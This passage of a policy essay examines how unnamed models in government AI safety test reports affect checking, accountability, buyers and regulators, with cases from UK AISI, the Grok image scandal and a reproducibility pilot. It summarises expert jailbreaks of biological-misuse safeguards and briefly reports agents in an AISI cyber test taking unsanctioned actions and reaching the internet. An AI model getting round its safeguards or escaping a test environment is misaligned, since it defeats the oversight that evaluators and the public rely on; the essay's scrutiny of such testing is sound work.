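All of these methods take time and specialist knowledge, and some need expensive computers. AI companies have all three, and so do some attackers. Most customers would not think to compare model cards or look for a chart caption in a research paper. Anonymity therefore hides a result from customers more effectively than from a developer's competitors or the skilled attackers it might be meant to stop.

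People who can't properly identify a model can still guess, and a wrong guess can damage a developer whose product nobody tested. The system that AISI's expert broke in 10 minutes is an obvious target for speculation. Readers know that it was a leading system, but they can't be sure when it was released relative to the system that lasted seven hours, because AISI wrote in one place that the releases were six months apart and in another that the tests were. Many pairs of models could fit, yet someone on social media could confidently attribute the result to any company.

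The reused labels make this kind of mistake more likely. A reader who discovers that "Model B" in the persuasion chapter is a version of GPT-4o might assume, without evidence, that "Model B" in the safeguards chapter is too. The reader would then credit OpenAI with the system that lasted seven hours, and might start looking for the company behind the weak one.

A developer wrongly linked to a bad result would struggle to clear its name. It could deny that the result was about its model, but it might not know whether AISI had tested the model through the public version, and ministers refuse to say which models AISI has tested. The developer whose model produced the result could settle the matter, but only by admitting to it.

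Testers can protect uninvolved companies from blame by naming all the models they tested without linking the names to the scores, as the Network did in its language tests. But this protects the tested developers much less, because readers know that either Mistral AI or Google made the less safe model.

### How testers can hide the clues

Testers who want stronger anonymity can publish less precise dates. If AISI grouped releases into six-month periods and plotted each model at the middle of its period, a point could be up to three months off. When the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, it grows by about 30 percent in three months. The chart would still show a steep rise, but readers could measure its speed less accurately and couldn't see a short pause.

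Testers can also publish fewer details about each model. Without the language list, Model B could have been almost any smaller open-weight model that could use tools. But readers would have been unable to ask whether official support for a language makes a model safer in it. Model B passed 35 percent of its tasks in French and 24 percent in English, both of which its developer supports, and about 20 percent in Farsi, Korean and Kiswahili, which its developer does not support. Similarly, if Seah and colleagues had left out the settings for Models E and F, readers would have lost a possible explanation for why temperature affected the two models so differently.

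Private test questions prevent outsiders from identifying a model by rerunning the test, but they also prevent researchers from checking the score. Rounding the scores would make matches less certain but would hide small differences between models.

None of these measures would have hidden the three models in the persuasion chapter. To hide them, AISI would have had to leave out the chart or rewrite its caption and stop citing the study. Readers would then have lost the explanation of how the researchers measured accuracy, and anyone who knew the study could still have recognised the result.

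## What does a missing name do to checking and comparing results?

Without a model's name, outsiders can't repeat a government test on the same model. They also often can't tell whether two scores differ because models improved over time or because the models came from different companies. Some checks would be impossible even with the name, because the test questions are secret.

### Three kinds of check

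Researchers rerun a test to check whether the same steps give the same score. They need the exact model version, questions, code and settings to do this.

When researchers repeat a test independently, they write their own questions and code and see whether they reach the same conclusion about the model. To do this, they need to know which model the original testers used and what ability they measured.

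Readers who compare results over time need scores from similar tests and the date of each model. To see which companies improved, they also need to know who made each model.

| Check | If only the name is missing | If only the questions are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the test | fails | fails |
| Repeating it independently | fails | possible |
| Comparing results over time | shows the overall trend, but not who improved | possible if one tester keeps using the same questions |

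The International Network's 2025 tests of AI agents fail the first check mainly because the models are unnamed. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks and the testers reported many of their settings, so an outsider is missing little besides the models' names. The same is true of AISI's colour-coded results on hacking puzzles, since 95 of those puzzles were public. For the science questions in the same publication, the names alone would not have allowed a rerun, because AISI kept the questions private. But if AISI had named the model it called Purple, a university biology department could have written its own questions, put them to the model, and checked whether it beat experts at suggesting ideas.

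Naming a model doesn't guarantee that anyone can check the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, points out that even a very detailed report may involve private versions of a model or private tests. AISI's report named Mythos Preview, but few outsiders could use the model or the simulated network it attacked.

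Secret questions are less of an obstacle to comparing models, as long as one tester gives every model the same questions. NIST (2026) does this in its blind tests, which use the same data and scoring for all the models that developers volunteer.

### The November 2024 pilot

The first joint exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the best public example of testers tracing a disagreement to its cause. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. One test was GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems. According to the Network, the teams met every week and wrote down their choices, such as the temperature and the limit on answer length.

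All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet the American team got a score of 96.4 percent and the Singaporean team got 89.9 percent. The British team got 94.8 percent.

Because all three teams had tested the same model, they could rule out the most obvious explanation, that one model was better at maths than another. The shared examples made the prompt an unlikely cause of the gap between Singapore and the US. The teams then exchanged their code and logs and read the model's answers together.

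They traced the gap to output parsing and token limits. Output parsing is the step where a program extracts the final answer from a longer text. If the program extracts the wrong part, it marks a correct answer as wrong. A token limit caps the length of the model's output, and if the cap is too low, the output ends before the model reaches the answer.

After the teams fixed the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the correction changed the result on about 83 of them. More than half of the model's apparent mistakes came from how Singapore had set up the test.

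If each institute had tested a different unnamed model, readers could easily have mistaken the original scores for a ranking, with the model Singapore tested in last place. They would have had no reason to suspect a fault in the software.

The teams also disagreed on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The American team got an F1 score of 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the British team 73.3. An F1 score is higher when a model gives more of the right answer and lower when it adds anything else. Nobody had made a mistake this time, but the American team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two had used basic instructions. Since the model was the same, the spread of more than nine points reflects the testers' choices, and perhaps small differences in how each team ran the model.

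The three institutes needed the model's name for their diagnosis, but they did not need to publish it. Publishing it made the result useful to everyone else. Meta had reported a score of 96.8 percent for the model, Llama 3.1 405B, on GSM8K, so readers can see that Singapore's first score was out of line and its corrected score was not. A laboratory setting up its own tests can also run the model on GSM8K, and if it gets 90 percent, it should first suspect its own software.

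The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that testers compare a small early run with the developer's own scores or other published results, and investigate any large difference. One reason is that companies hosting a model sometimes run a degraded copy, such as one with its parameters stored less precisely to save money. Testers can't use a published score for "Model A" in this check unless they know which model it is.

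Few results get checked by a second organisation even when the models have names. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in 51.9 percent of cases. Disagreements like the one in the pilot therefore seem to be common, but readers can only notice them if they know that two scores describe the same model. Reuel and colleagues first had to match the names, because sources referred to the same model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4".

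Readers can now compare two governments' results on DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI put the model about eight months behind the best American models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The results probably differ because AISI measured only hacking, while CAISI combined a wider set of benchmarks. If both institutes had called the model "Model A", nobody outside them would have known that their results for it differed.

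### Ten minutes and seven hours

The safeguard comparison in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* is much harder to interpret. Breaking one unnamed system's protections against biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes, while breaking another's took more than seven hours. The AI Security Institute dates the two systems six months apart.

In its press release of 18 December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government presented this result as progress. It said the time needed had risen from minutes to several hours "between model generations", and called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement". Many readers will assume that this compares an older and a newer model from the same company.

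AISI did not say that the same company made both systems. In the same chapter, it reported that safeguards also differ widely between companies at the same date. Breaking the safeguards of two recent leading models took very different amounts of expert time, again for biological misuse. A difference between companies could therefore account for the whole 40-fold gap, even if safeguards had not improved.

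Three invented cases show the problem. In each, an expert tests both companies' systems at the start and end of the six months:

| Case | Company behind the weaker system | Company behind the stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| One company improved | 10 minutes, then 7 hours | the same company |
| Two companies, neither improved | 10 minutes both times | 7 hours both times |
| Two companies, one improved | 10 minutes both times | 1 hour, then 7 hours |

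AISI's two figures are for the weaker system at the start and the stronger system at the end, so all three cases would produce the same published result. In the last case, the better company was already six times ahead and then improved sevenfold, which gives a 42-fold difference. Readers know only the product of these two numbers, so they can't say how much safeguards improved without knowing at least one of them.

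Some of the progress was probably real, since AISI knew which systems it was comparing and offered them as an example of improvement. But it warned that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on which systems and types of misuse one measures. The press release mentioned that protection still varies between companies, but not that this variation might explain part of the 40-fold figure.

The difference affects what a government should do next. If the whole industry is improving quickly, the weak systems may soon catch up without any pressure. If most of the gap is between companies, better defences already exist and some developers are not using them.

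Naming the systems would have shown readers whether one company or two were involved. AISI could also have told them this in a sentence without naming anyone. Either way, the measurement would still have been imprecise, because AISI described one attack on each system, and the time an expert takes depends partly on luck and on which weaknesses are already public. The 10-minute attack used a public weakness, and the same expert might have needed much longer if nobody had published it.

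### How results age

A correct result can go out of date because developers keep changing their models. The AI Security Institute warned in its list of limitations that models can be updated after release and may behave differently in the real world. According to tairc, Google's "latest" labels move to a new model whenever one comes out, while OpenAI offers dated versions that customers can keep using.

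When a tester publishes a model's name and version, readers can check whether that version is still on sale. The developer can announce that it has fixed a weakness, and an outside researcher can test the new version. None of this is possible for the unnamed system that AISI's expert broke in 10 minutes. Its developer may have fixed the weakness within a week or never. AISI could add a note to the report or withdraw the figure, but outsiders can't tell whether it should, and people can keep quoting the 10 minutes as if it described a current product.

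The Network's pilot shows how a correction can work when the model is named. Singapore's old and new scores appear side by side, so anyone who had used the 89.9 percent figure for Llama 3.1 405B could see that it was wrong and replace it.

Changing versions also distort AISI's trend charts, which date each model by its first release even when AISI tested a later checkpoint. In the persuasion study, two versions of GPT-4o differed in accuracy by about 12.5 percentage points, but such a chart would date both to May 2024.

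Wrong dates can also change the apparent speed of progress. Suppose the best model at one date can do hacking tasks that take a person 10 minutes, and the best model two years later can do tasks that take a person 80 minutes. The task length has doubled three times in 24 months, or once every eight months. If the chart places the earlier model eight months too early, the three doublings seem to take 32 months, and the doubling time seems to be almost 11 months.

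Because AISI didn't publish the names and versions, readers know the direction of the error but can't move each point to the right date and work out how large the error is.

### What reporting standards require

Since August 2025, several groups have proposed standards for reporting AI tests. The standards that cover the model's identity treat the exact version as basic information, but they differ on whether testers should publish it or only record it.

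| Standard | Main use | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM, August 2025 | reports on tests of chemical and biological abilities | publish the version, and say whether it is the one released |
| *Evaluation Cards*, June 2026 | published results of many kinds | link each score to one model identifier |
| International Network's guidance, July 2026 | automated tests by outside testers | record the version, the host and the settings |
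| Canadian guidance, July 2026 | tests of all kinds | tell readers the model, the version and the settings |

McCaslin and colleagues drew up the most demanding rules on versions, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, companies and other groups. They want a report to state which safeguards were on during the test. If the testers examined only an earlier version, the report must also estimate how much its abilities differ from those of the public version to earn full marks. A reader of AISI's trend charts would need this kind of information to judge how much the later checkpoints matter.

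McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard mainly for AI companies, which nearly always name their own models, but they count government institutes among the bodies that publish such reports. Under the standard, a company can leave out a detail that could help someone misuse a model, show it to an independent body such as a government institute, and print a statement from that body. McCaslin and colleagues suggest this for details such as methods of attack, and do not list the model's identity among them.

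The Network's guidance is easier to reconcile with anonymity. It tells testers to record the version, because their logs may otherwise be impossible to interpret or reproduce later, but a tester could do this and still publish the score under "Model A". The guidance also doesn't cover tests of safeguards, so it doesn't apply to comparisons like the one between 10 minutes and seven hours.

The Canadian guidance, published by ISED, covers safeguard tests. It asks for the model's details so that others can repeat the test or judge whether the result applies to their own use of the model. It also asks testers to disclose their relationship with the developer. An institute that depends on a company for early access can hardly disclose that relationship usefully without naming the company.

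None of these documents binds AISI or CAISI. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced the American draft guidance in January 2026, describes adoption as voluntary and says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Some of the anonymous results also predate the standards. AISI published its colour-coded results more than a year before STREAM, and the Network released its agent tests a month before. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out four months after STREAM but before the other three standards.

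Testers who name a model often leave out other details needed to rerun the test. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 percent of the results they examined lacked at least one basic detail, such as the temperature or the wording of the prompt. The Network gave many of these details for its agent tests but did not name the models.

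## Who can be held to account for an unnamed result?

When AISI publishes a weakness without naming the product, outsiders can't ask the developer to explain it. They also can't judge whether AISI tested the right products or pressed the developer hard enough afterwards. In early 2026, for example, Parliament asked about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after it had produced sexualised images of real people on a huge scale. The minister declined to say whether AISI had assessed Grok or what the government knew.

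### The harm and the regulators' response

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok's account there to alter photographs of real women and children, for instance by removing their clothes. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.

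The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, produced a higher estimate for a slightly longer period. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the centre took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days, and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and about 23,000 of those showed children. The figure for children is less precise, because the sample would have contained only about 100 such images. Sampling error alone could put the true number between roughly 18,000 and 28,000.

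Ofcom, which regulates online services in Britain, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) said X had reported taking steps to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases it can ask a court to block a site. The case was still open in mid-October, and Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties over illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

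Vergnolle (2026) explained in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the European Commission was also still investigating in December. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its own service, but none of the three annual reports it had filed mentioned Grok as a possible risk.

Regulators knew which company to investigate because the images appeared in public under Grok's name. AISI does its work before the public can see any harm, so the question for AISI was whether anyone in government had known about the problem in advance.

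AISI had some reason to look, because Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, had told a Commons committee that the institute's focus included the use of AI to enable child sexual abuse. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) also lists xAI among the developers that agreed in November 2023 to work with governments on testing models before release. But that agreement covered only "the most extreme risks", and the companies may not have thought that it included fake sexual images.

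### What the minister said

An MP asked on 29 January 2026 whether AISI had assessed Grok for harms before its launch. Narayan replied on 10 February that AISI "actively works with labs to improve safeguards" once it has found weaknesses, but did not say whether it had done so. On 20 February the department received another question, about what information it held on AISI's assessment of Grok. Narayan again declined to answer on 5 March. He cited commercial and security sensitivities, as he had in January when he would not say whether xAI and three other developers had given AISI early access.

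Ministers have a reasonable argument for refusing every question about whether AISI has tested a particular model, even when the true answer would do no harm. If a minister said "no" about every model that AISI had not tested and declined to comment on the rest, MPs would soon realise that "no comment" meant "yes". A minister who wants to keep any of the answers secret therefore has to withhold all of them.

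But this only works if ministers are consistent, and they were not. In the House of Commons in May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, Narayan praised AISI for engaging with "all the frontier companies" before they released their models, and mentioned Anthropic's Mythos as an example. In July he named three developers that were giving AISI early access to their recent models. By then the government was willing to discuss access when it reflected well on AISI, which made its silence about Grok harder to defend as a general rule.

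Narayan's remark about "all the frontier companies" doesn't show whether AISI tested Grok. He did not say whether he counted xAI among them, and AISI could engage with a company without testing its model.

### What Parliament could not find out

The minister's answers left several accounts of events possible, and the people with something to explain are different in each:

| What may have happened | Who would need to explain it |
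|---|---|
| AISI asked for early access to Grok and xAI refused | xAI |
| AISI never asked for access | AISI |
| AISI tested Grok but not its ability to edit photographs | AISI, for its choice of tests |
| AISI tested photo editing and missed the problem | AISI, for the quality of its tests |
| AISI warned xAI, which released the feature anyway | xAI, and ministers if they knew |
| AISI warned xAI, which tried to fix the problem and failed | xAI, and AISI if it had accepted the fix |

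The public record doesn't show which of these is right. Narayan's July list did not include xAI, which makes the first two a little more likely, but the list described access six months after the scandal. AISI's best-known published results concern text, software and hacking, so it could also have tested Grok thoroughly without asking it to alter a photograph.

Parliament would therefore have learned less from a simple "yes" from the minister than it seems. Vergnolle points out that Grok comes in three variants, and the version built into X is a different service from the Grok app. MPs would have needed to know which version AISI had tested, and for what, to learn anything about the images.

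The silence can also be unfair to AISI. In the May exchange, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that AISI's "pre-release analysis of AI models" had not prevented Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Listeners could have concluded that AISI had examined Grok and failed to prevent the images. Narayan replied that many of the images were illegal and that the government would enforce the law, but he did not say whether AISI had ever had the chance to examine Grok. If AISI had not had that chance, he left it to take some of the blame for another organisation's failure.

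### Fixing weaknesses in private

The government mainly answers concerns about secrecy by saying that AISI gets weaknesses fixed. Secrecy can give a developer time to repair a flaw before attackers hear of it, and the developer may speak more openly with testers who won't publish what it tells them.

The government has presented AISI's private work as its main protection before AI models are released. Two weeks after his first answer about Grok, Narayan gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, recorded in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Shami Chakrabarti, a member of the House of Lords, put it to him that Britain has no system for approving AI products before release, as it does for medicines. Narayan said that most of the relevant law applies after release, and that AISI makes up for this by assessing models beforehand and helping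 developers to reduce the risks. In the same weeks, the government refused to say whether this work had covered Grok.

Developers do fix some of the weaknesses that AISI finds, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their repairs. If a company describes the attack in enough detail, an outsider can try it on the current product.

These examples don't show how often companies fix weaknesses that are reported to them privately. Suppose AISI reported 50 weaknesses in a year, and companies fixed 20 and wrote publicly about ten of those fixes. The public would see the ten fixes but none of the 30 weaknesses left in place. A company has little reason to announce that it rejected AISI's advice, and AISI does not normally name companies that reject it. Outsiders also can't usually see how long a company took to act, or whether AISI tested the product again.

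Ofcom's dealings with Musk's companies show how a public body can report on fixes more openly. During its investigation, Ofcom found that some X users could view pornography without proving they were adults. It raised the problem with X, which changed the service. Ofcom then published its finding and X's change, and stopped pursuing that part of the case, though it can return to it. Anyone with an unverified account can now check whether the restriction works.

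Ofcom's handling of the separate Grok app is a closer parallel to AISI's position. Ofcom had no power to investigate the creation of illegal images in the app because of gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots. It spoke to xAI anyway, and the company blocked people from using the app to make or view images of real people in revealing clothes. The company, now called SpaceXAI, later stopped users in Britain from making pornographic images with the app or having sexually explicit conversations with its companion chatbots. Ofcom named the company when it announced these changes.

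Because the public knew which product was involved, journalists could also check X's fix for gaps. After X restricted image editing on 14 January, Engadget noted reports that the separate app could still undress people in photographs. If the government had said only that "Company A" had improved "Model A", nobody could have found the gap by trying the product.

Ofcom's example is only a partial guide for AISI. X was already facing a possible fine, and ministers were seeking powers to bring more chatbots under the law, so X's sister company had strong reasons to cooperate. Ofcom can also force X to hand over information. The Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) describes a ruling of 30 October in which a court rejected challenges by X, TikTok, Meta and WhatsApp to that power. AISI has no comparable power, so a developer that dislikes publicity can stop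 sharing its models. Still, Ofcom published its account only after the company had made the changes, and AISI could do the same.

### What MPs asked for in 2024

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, MPs who examine the government's work on technology, had asked for much of the missing information about a year and a half before the Grok scandal. The technology secretary had declined to tell the House of Commons which models AISI would test before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given AISI early access, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet.

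In its report that May, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government to publish:

- which models AISI had tested before release;
- what kind of tests it had run, and a summary of the findings;
- whether developers had changed their models as a result;
- whether any developer had refused to make a change that AISI had asked for;
- which models AISI had been unable to get, and why.

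If any developer had refused access, the committee wrote, the government "should name them" and set out their justification.

Regular answers to these questions would have resolved most of the uncertainty over Grok. The question about refused changes is especially useful because it covers cases that stay hidden when problems are handled privately. But the committee asked for only one reply, covering tests up to 2024, so even a full answer would not have covered a feature that caused harm at the end of 2025.

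The usual argument that naming a developer would put access at risk is much weaker when the company has already refused access. AISI can't lose access it doesn't have, although a public rebuke might make later negotiations harder. The committee also had a specific reason to name these companies, which had reportedly agreed at the 2023 summit to let governments test their models. A refusal would break that public promise.

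The committee was right to ask for the reasons as well as the names. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld its new Mythos model from AISI because the White House had asked it to wait. A list of only the companies' names would have made this look like Anthropic's own choice.

The government's reply came out on 10 January 2025 as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). A general election had changed the government since the committee made its request. Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, a law firm's summary of the reply, says the new government promised to put AISI on a statutory footing and was still working on agreements with developers for access to models before and after release. The summary does not mention any tested models or any developers that had refused access.

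The answers about Grok show that ministers did not adopt the committee's approach in the following year. In July 2026, Narayan finally answered part of the question about access by listing three developers, but he did not say what AISI had found in their models or whether the developers had refused to change anything.

### Criticism of voluntary testing

Some of the best-known criticism of AISI is about its lack of power, which is a different problem from unnamed results. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, published its criticism on 17 May 2024. AISI released its colour-coded results three days later, so the criticism can't have been a response to the missing names.

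Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) could test a model only if the developer agreed, and could neither stop the release of an unsafe model nor insist on further tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that testing means little without a legal power to approve products before they go on sale. It also doubted how much laboratory tests can show, because developers can train a model on the test questions or choose tests that suit it, and a small later change to the model can undo its safeguards. It added that a product's safety also depends on where and how people use it.

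Publishing names would not solve these problems. If AISI had named all five models in May 2024, it would still have had no power to keep any of them off the market. Naming the model also doesn't improve a poor test. Giving a government the power to approve models might not lead to named results either, since it could require tests by law and keep the scores secret.

The two problems make each other worse. A tester that can't order a developer to fix a weakness has to rely on persuasion, and one way to persuade a company is to tell its customers about the problem. AISI gives up much of that pressure by withholding names. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported that many evaluators said current testing practices served companies better than the public or regulators. The institute was not writing about anonymity, but unnamed results fit the same pattern, because the developer learns how its model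 did without the public finding out.

Critics in Parliament, too, have focused on the lack of compulsion. Dodds used the Grok images to argue that Britain should review its voluntary approach, and Chakrabarti was concerned that no regulator could keep a harmful product off the market. The Commons committee is the clearest example of a critic that also asked for names. It argued that failing to get early access would damage AISI's ability to build public trust, and it wanted the public to know which companies were responsible.

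### Scrutiny of the testers

AISI spends public money, so Parliament also needs to know whether it is doing its job well. Narayan said in October 2025 that AISI had tested more than 30 models, but Parliament can't tell from that total whether AISI tested the products that mattered most or found their most serious weaknesses.

MPs can still question ministers about AISI, but unnamed results limit what they can ask. At the human rights committee, the MP Chi Onwurah raised AISI's finding that its testers had broken the safeguards of every system in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and asked Narayan whether Britain could cope. Narayan praised the skill of AISI's staff and said he would not be so complacent as to claim deep confidence. The report did not name the company whose safeguards had failed in 10 minutes, so Onwurah could not ask why they had failed so quickly or what AISI had told the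 company to do.

A committee can also have trouble reaching the testers. On 7 September 2026, Liam Byrne complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, about a delay in arranging a meeting (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). His committee had asked in July to meet AISI as part of an inquiry into AI and the workforce. AISI did not respond until September, and then offered a date in the parliamentary recess, when members would be away. Byrne did not accuse AISI of hiding any results, but the delay shows that committees can't always question its staff promptly about gaps in its publications.

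AISI has been more open about one of its own failures. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported on 6 August that AISI had already disclosed the unsanctioned actions of agents in a cyber test it had run the week before. AISI named Anthropic and OpenAI as the models' developers, so outsiders could ask both companies why their models had behaved that way, and ask AISI why its test had let them reach the internet. AISI still decided what to disclose, but it gave MPs specific events to ask about.

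## What can consumers, buyers and regulators do with unnamed results?

Unnamed results can show people how much to worry about AI products in general, but they don't help anyone choose between products. Some regulators can learn the names in confidence, but ordinary customers can't.

### A choice between three products

Suppose a government tester measures how often three chatbots comply with harmful requests and publishes the rates, 10, 20 and 60 percent, without naming the products. A company that wants to buy one of them, and knows nothing else about their safety, should expect whichever it picks to comply 30 percent of the time, the average of the three. If the tester had published the names, the company could choose the product that complies 10 percent of the time.

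Names are worth much less when the products are alike, as two more invented cases show:

| Case | Compliance rates | Expected rate without names | Best rate with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products differ | 10%, 20%, 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Products are similar | 28%, 30%, 32% | 30% | 28% |
| Every product fails | 98%, 99%, 100% | 99% | 98% |

The last row is close to what AISI found in May 2024, when every model it attacked answered almost every harmful question at least once. Buyers would have gained more from seeing names in the results for direct questions, where Green complied far more often than the other models.

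Picking the most capable product would not help a buyer much when the names are missing, because AISI found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack.

Unnamed results still support some decisions. If every system can be broken, every buyer should assume its own can be. It should limit the data and tools the model can reach, keep records of what the model does, and have a person approve risky actions. Raconteur drew a similar lesson from AISI's anonymous results, advising firms in finance, healthcare and other regulated industries to test AI systems themselves, as they would any other high-risk infrastructure, and not to leave security to a trusted supplier.

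Extra protection doesn't fully make up for not knowing the names, though. If the buyer in the first example adds a filter that stops half of the harmful answers, its expected rate falls from 30 percent to 15 percent. That is still higher than the safest product's rate without a filter. If the buyer chose the worst product, its rate is 30 percent even with the filter.

### Consumers

People choosing a chatbot for themselves can't run thousands of test prompts, and they can't use a government's results without knowing which products they describe. Villegas (2024) reported in *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to dangerous prompts, UK Government finds* that the government confirmed, after AISI published its 2024 findings, that the public was using the models it had tested. Users learned that their chatbot might be one of the five tested models, but they had no reason to switch, because the alternative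 could have been worse.

Many consumers might not choose a model based on its safeguards even if test results named it. Protections against biological misuse mostly benefit other people, so a customer who never asks about weapons gains little from a model that refuses to discuss them. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager would care more about refusals, at least on subjects such as self-harm.

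Another unnamed result, from the persuasion study, matters to anyone who asks a chatbot about politics. Models made less accurate claims when researchers told them to use plenty of facts. If government reports named the models, journalists and product reviewers would pass such results on, which could also help people who never read the reports.

### Companies and public bodies

Organisations that buy AI need to know the model's name, version and configuration. Businesses often connect to a model through a programming interface and add their own instructions and filters, so a result for the model alone may be a poor guide to how often the finished product would misbehave.

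A buyer with all these details can reject a product, or ask the supplier whether it has fixed a particular weakness. The buyer can also write a contract that requires the supplier to give notice before changing the version, and repeat the most important tests after the change. Government agencies already use NIST's named results in this way when they buy face recognition software.

Without the names, a buyer could ask each supplier whether its product was the one that AISI broke in 10 minutes. A supplier that resells a model may not know, and the developer has no commercial reason to admit it. A large customer could instead ask bidders for AISI's private findings on their models, if the developers' agreements with AISI allow it, but a small firm would have little chance of getting them.

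American agencies have some help with testing. On 18 March 2026 CAISI announced an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles central purchasing for the federal government. The agreement supports USAi, a secure platform where federal staff can use AI models. GSA says agencies can try out models there before deciding what to buy.

NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes guidelines for testing AI systems before agencies start using them, and tools for measuring how well they work afterwards. In its own announcement, GSA adds that CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models on real government work. The two agencies will also write checklists for other agencies. Neither announcement mentions giving agencies CAISI's own results for named models.

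For many purchases, this kind of help is more useful than a copy of CAISI's results. An agency that wants to summarise benefit claims needs to know how well a model does that, and CAISI's tests of hacking or biology would not measure it. Because the agency runs the test itself, it also knows exactly which model and settings it used. But few agencies have the staff or the secret knowledge to measure whether a model's safeguards would stop a skilled attacker. GSA expects the partnership to stop agencies duplicating one another's work, but if CAISI withholds its safeguard results, agencies that care about safeguards will have to repeat some of its tests or go without the results.

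### Regulators

A regulator can sometimes learn the names without the public learning them. The European Union's AI Act gives its AI Office, part of the European Commission, legal powers over general-purpose models, the kind that underlie most chatbots. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can first demand documents and information, and that a developer can be fined for not replying or for giving a misleading answer.

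The office can also test a model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026, the office may do this when the information it has collected is not enough to judge whether a developer is obeying the Act, or when it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to run the tests.

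The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that month, describes what access can include. The Commission may ask for a model's weights, the computers that run it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't watch what the testers do. AISI has to negotiate for such access.

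The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They include fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, but the Commission says it still prefers to talk with developers first.

The Act doesn't guarantee the public access to any of the results. Article 92 doesn't require anyone to publish an evaluation, and Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to respect confidentiality. The explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 167* page says that authorities should protect trade secrets, confidential business information and national security, among other things. This protection applies to information they obtain "in carrying out their tasks". That wording is broader than the British and American exemptions for information obtained from someone else, so it could plausibly cover test results the AI Office produced itself.

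The name of a product on sale is hardly a trade secret, however, and the rules allow some disclosure. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can disclose information that a company calls confidential if the Commission disagrees with that label or if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. It must first give the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can issue a decision explaining its reasons for disclosure, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing the information. The Commission could therefore publish a named result over a developer's objections, but it isn't required to.

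A regulator with confidential access can protect customers without telling them anything. In an urgent case, the Commission can order a developer to keep a model off the market while it investigates. But regulators usually enforce a minimum standard, and if the products that comply 10 and 20 percent of the time both meet it, buyers still can't tell which is safer.

Britain has no equivalent law for AI models, and its existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields. Neither AISI nor the government appears to have said publicly whether regulators such as Ofcom or the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks, receive AISI's results with the models named. AISI used to share most of its results inside government, but that may not have included these regulators, because they work independently of ministers.

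Regulators could use the names to investigate individual companies quietly, but they couldn't easily warn a whole industry about a product they weren't allowed to name. If the FCA knew which system AISI had broken in 10 minutes, it could ask banks whether they used it and what other protections they had. It would struggle to keep the name secret, though, because a letter asking hundreds of banks about one product would soon reach the press.

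### The battery additive

The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was called until 1988, also had to decide whether to name the ordinary products it tested. *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history, describes how the Bureau published general findings about types of product but avoided brand names unless the makers agreed. The Bureau did name building materials in reports on how well they absorbed sound, because manufacturers had asked for the tests and architects needed the figures.

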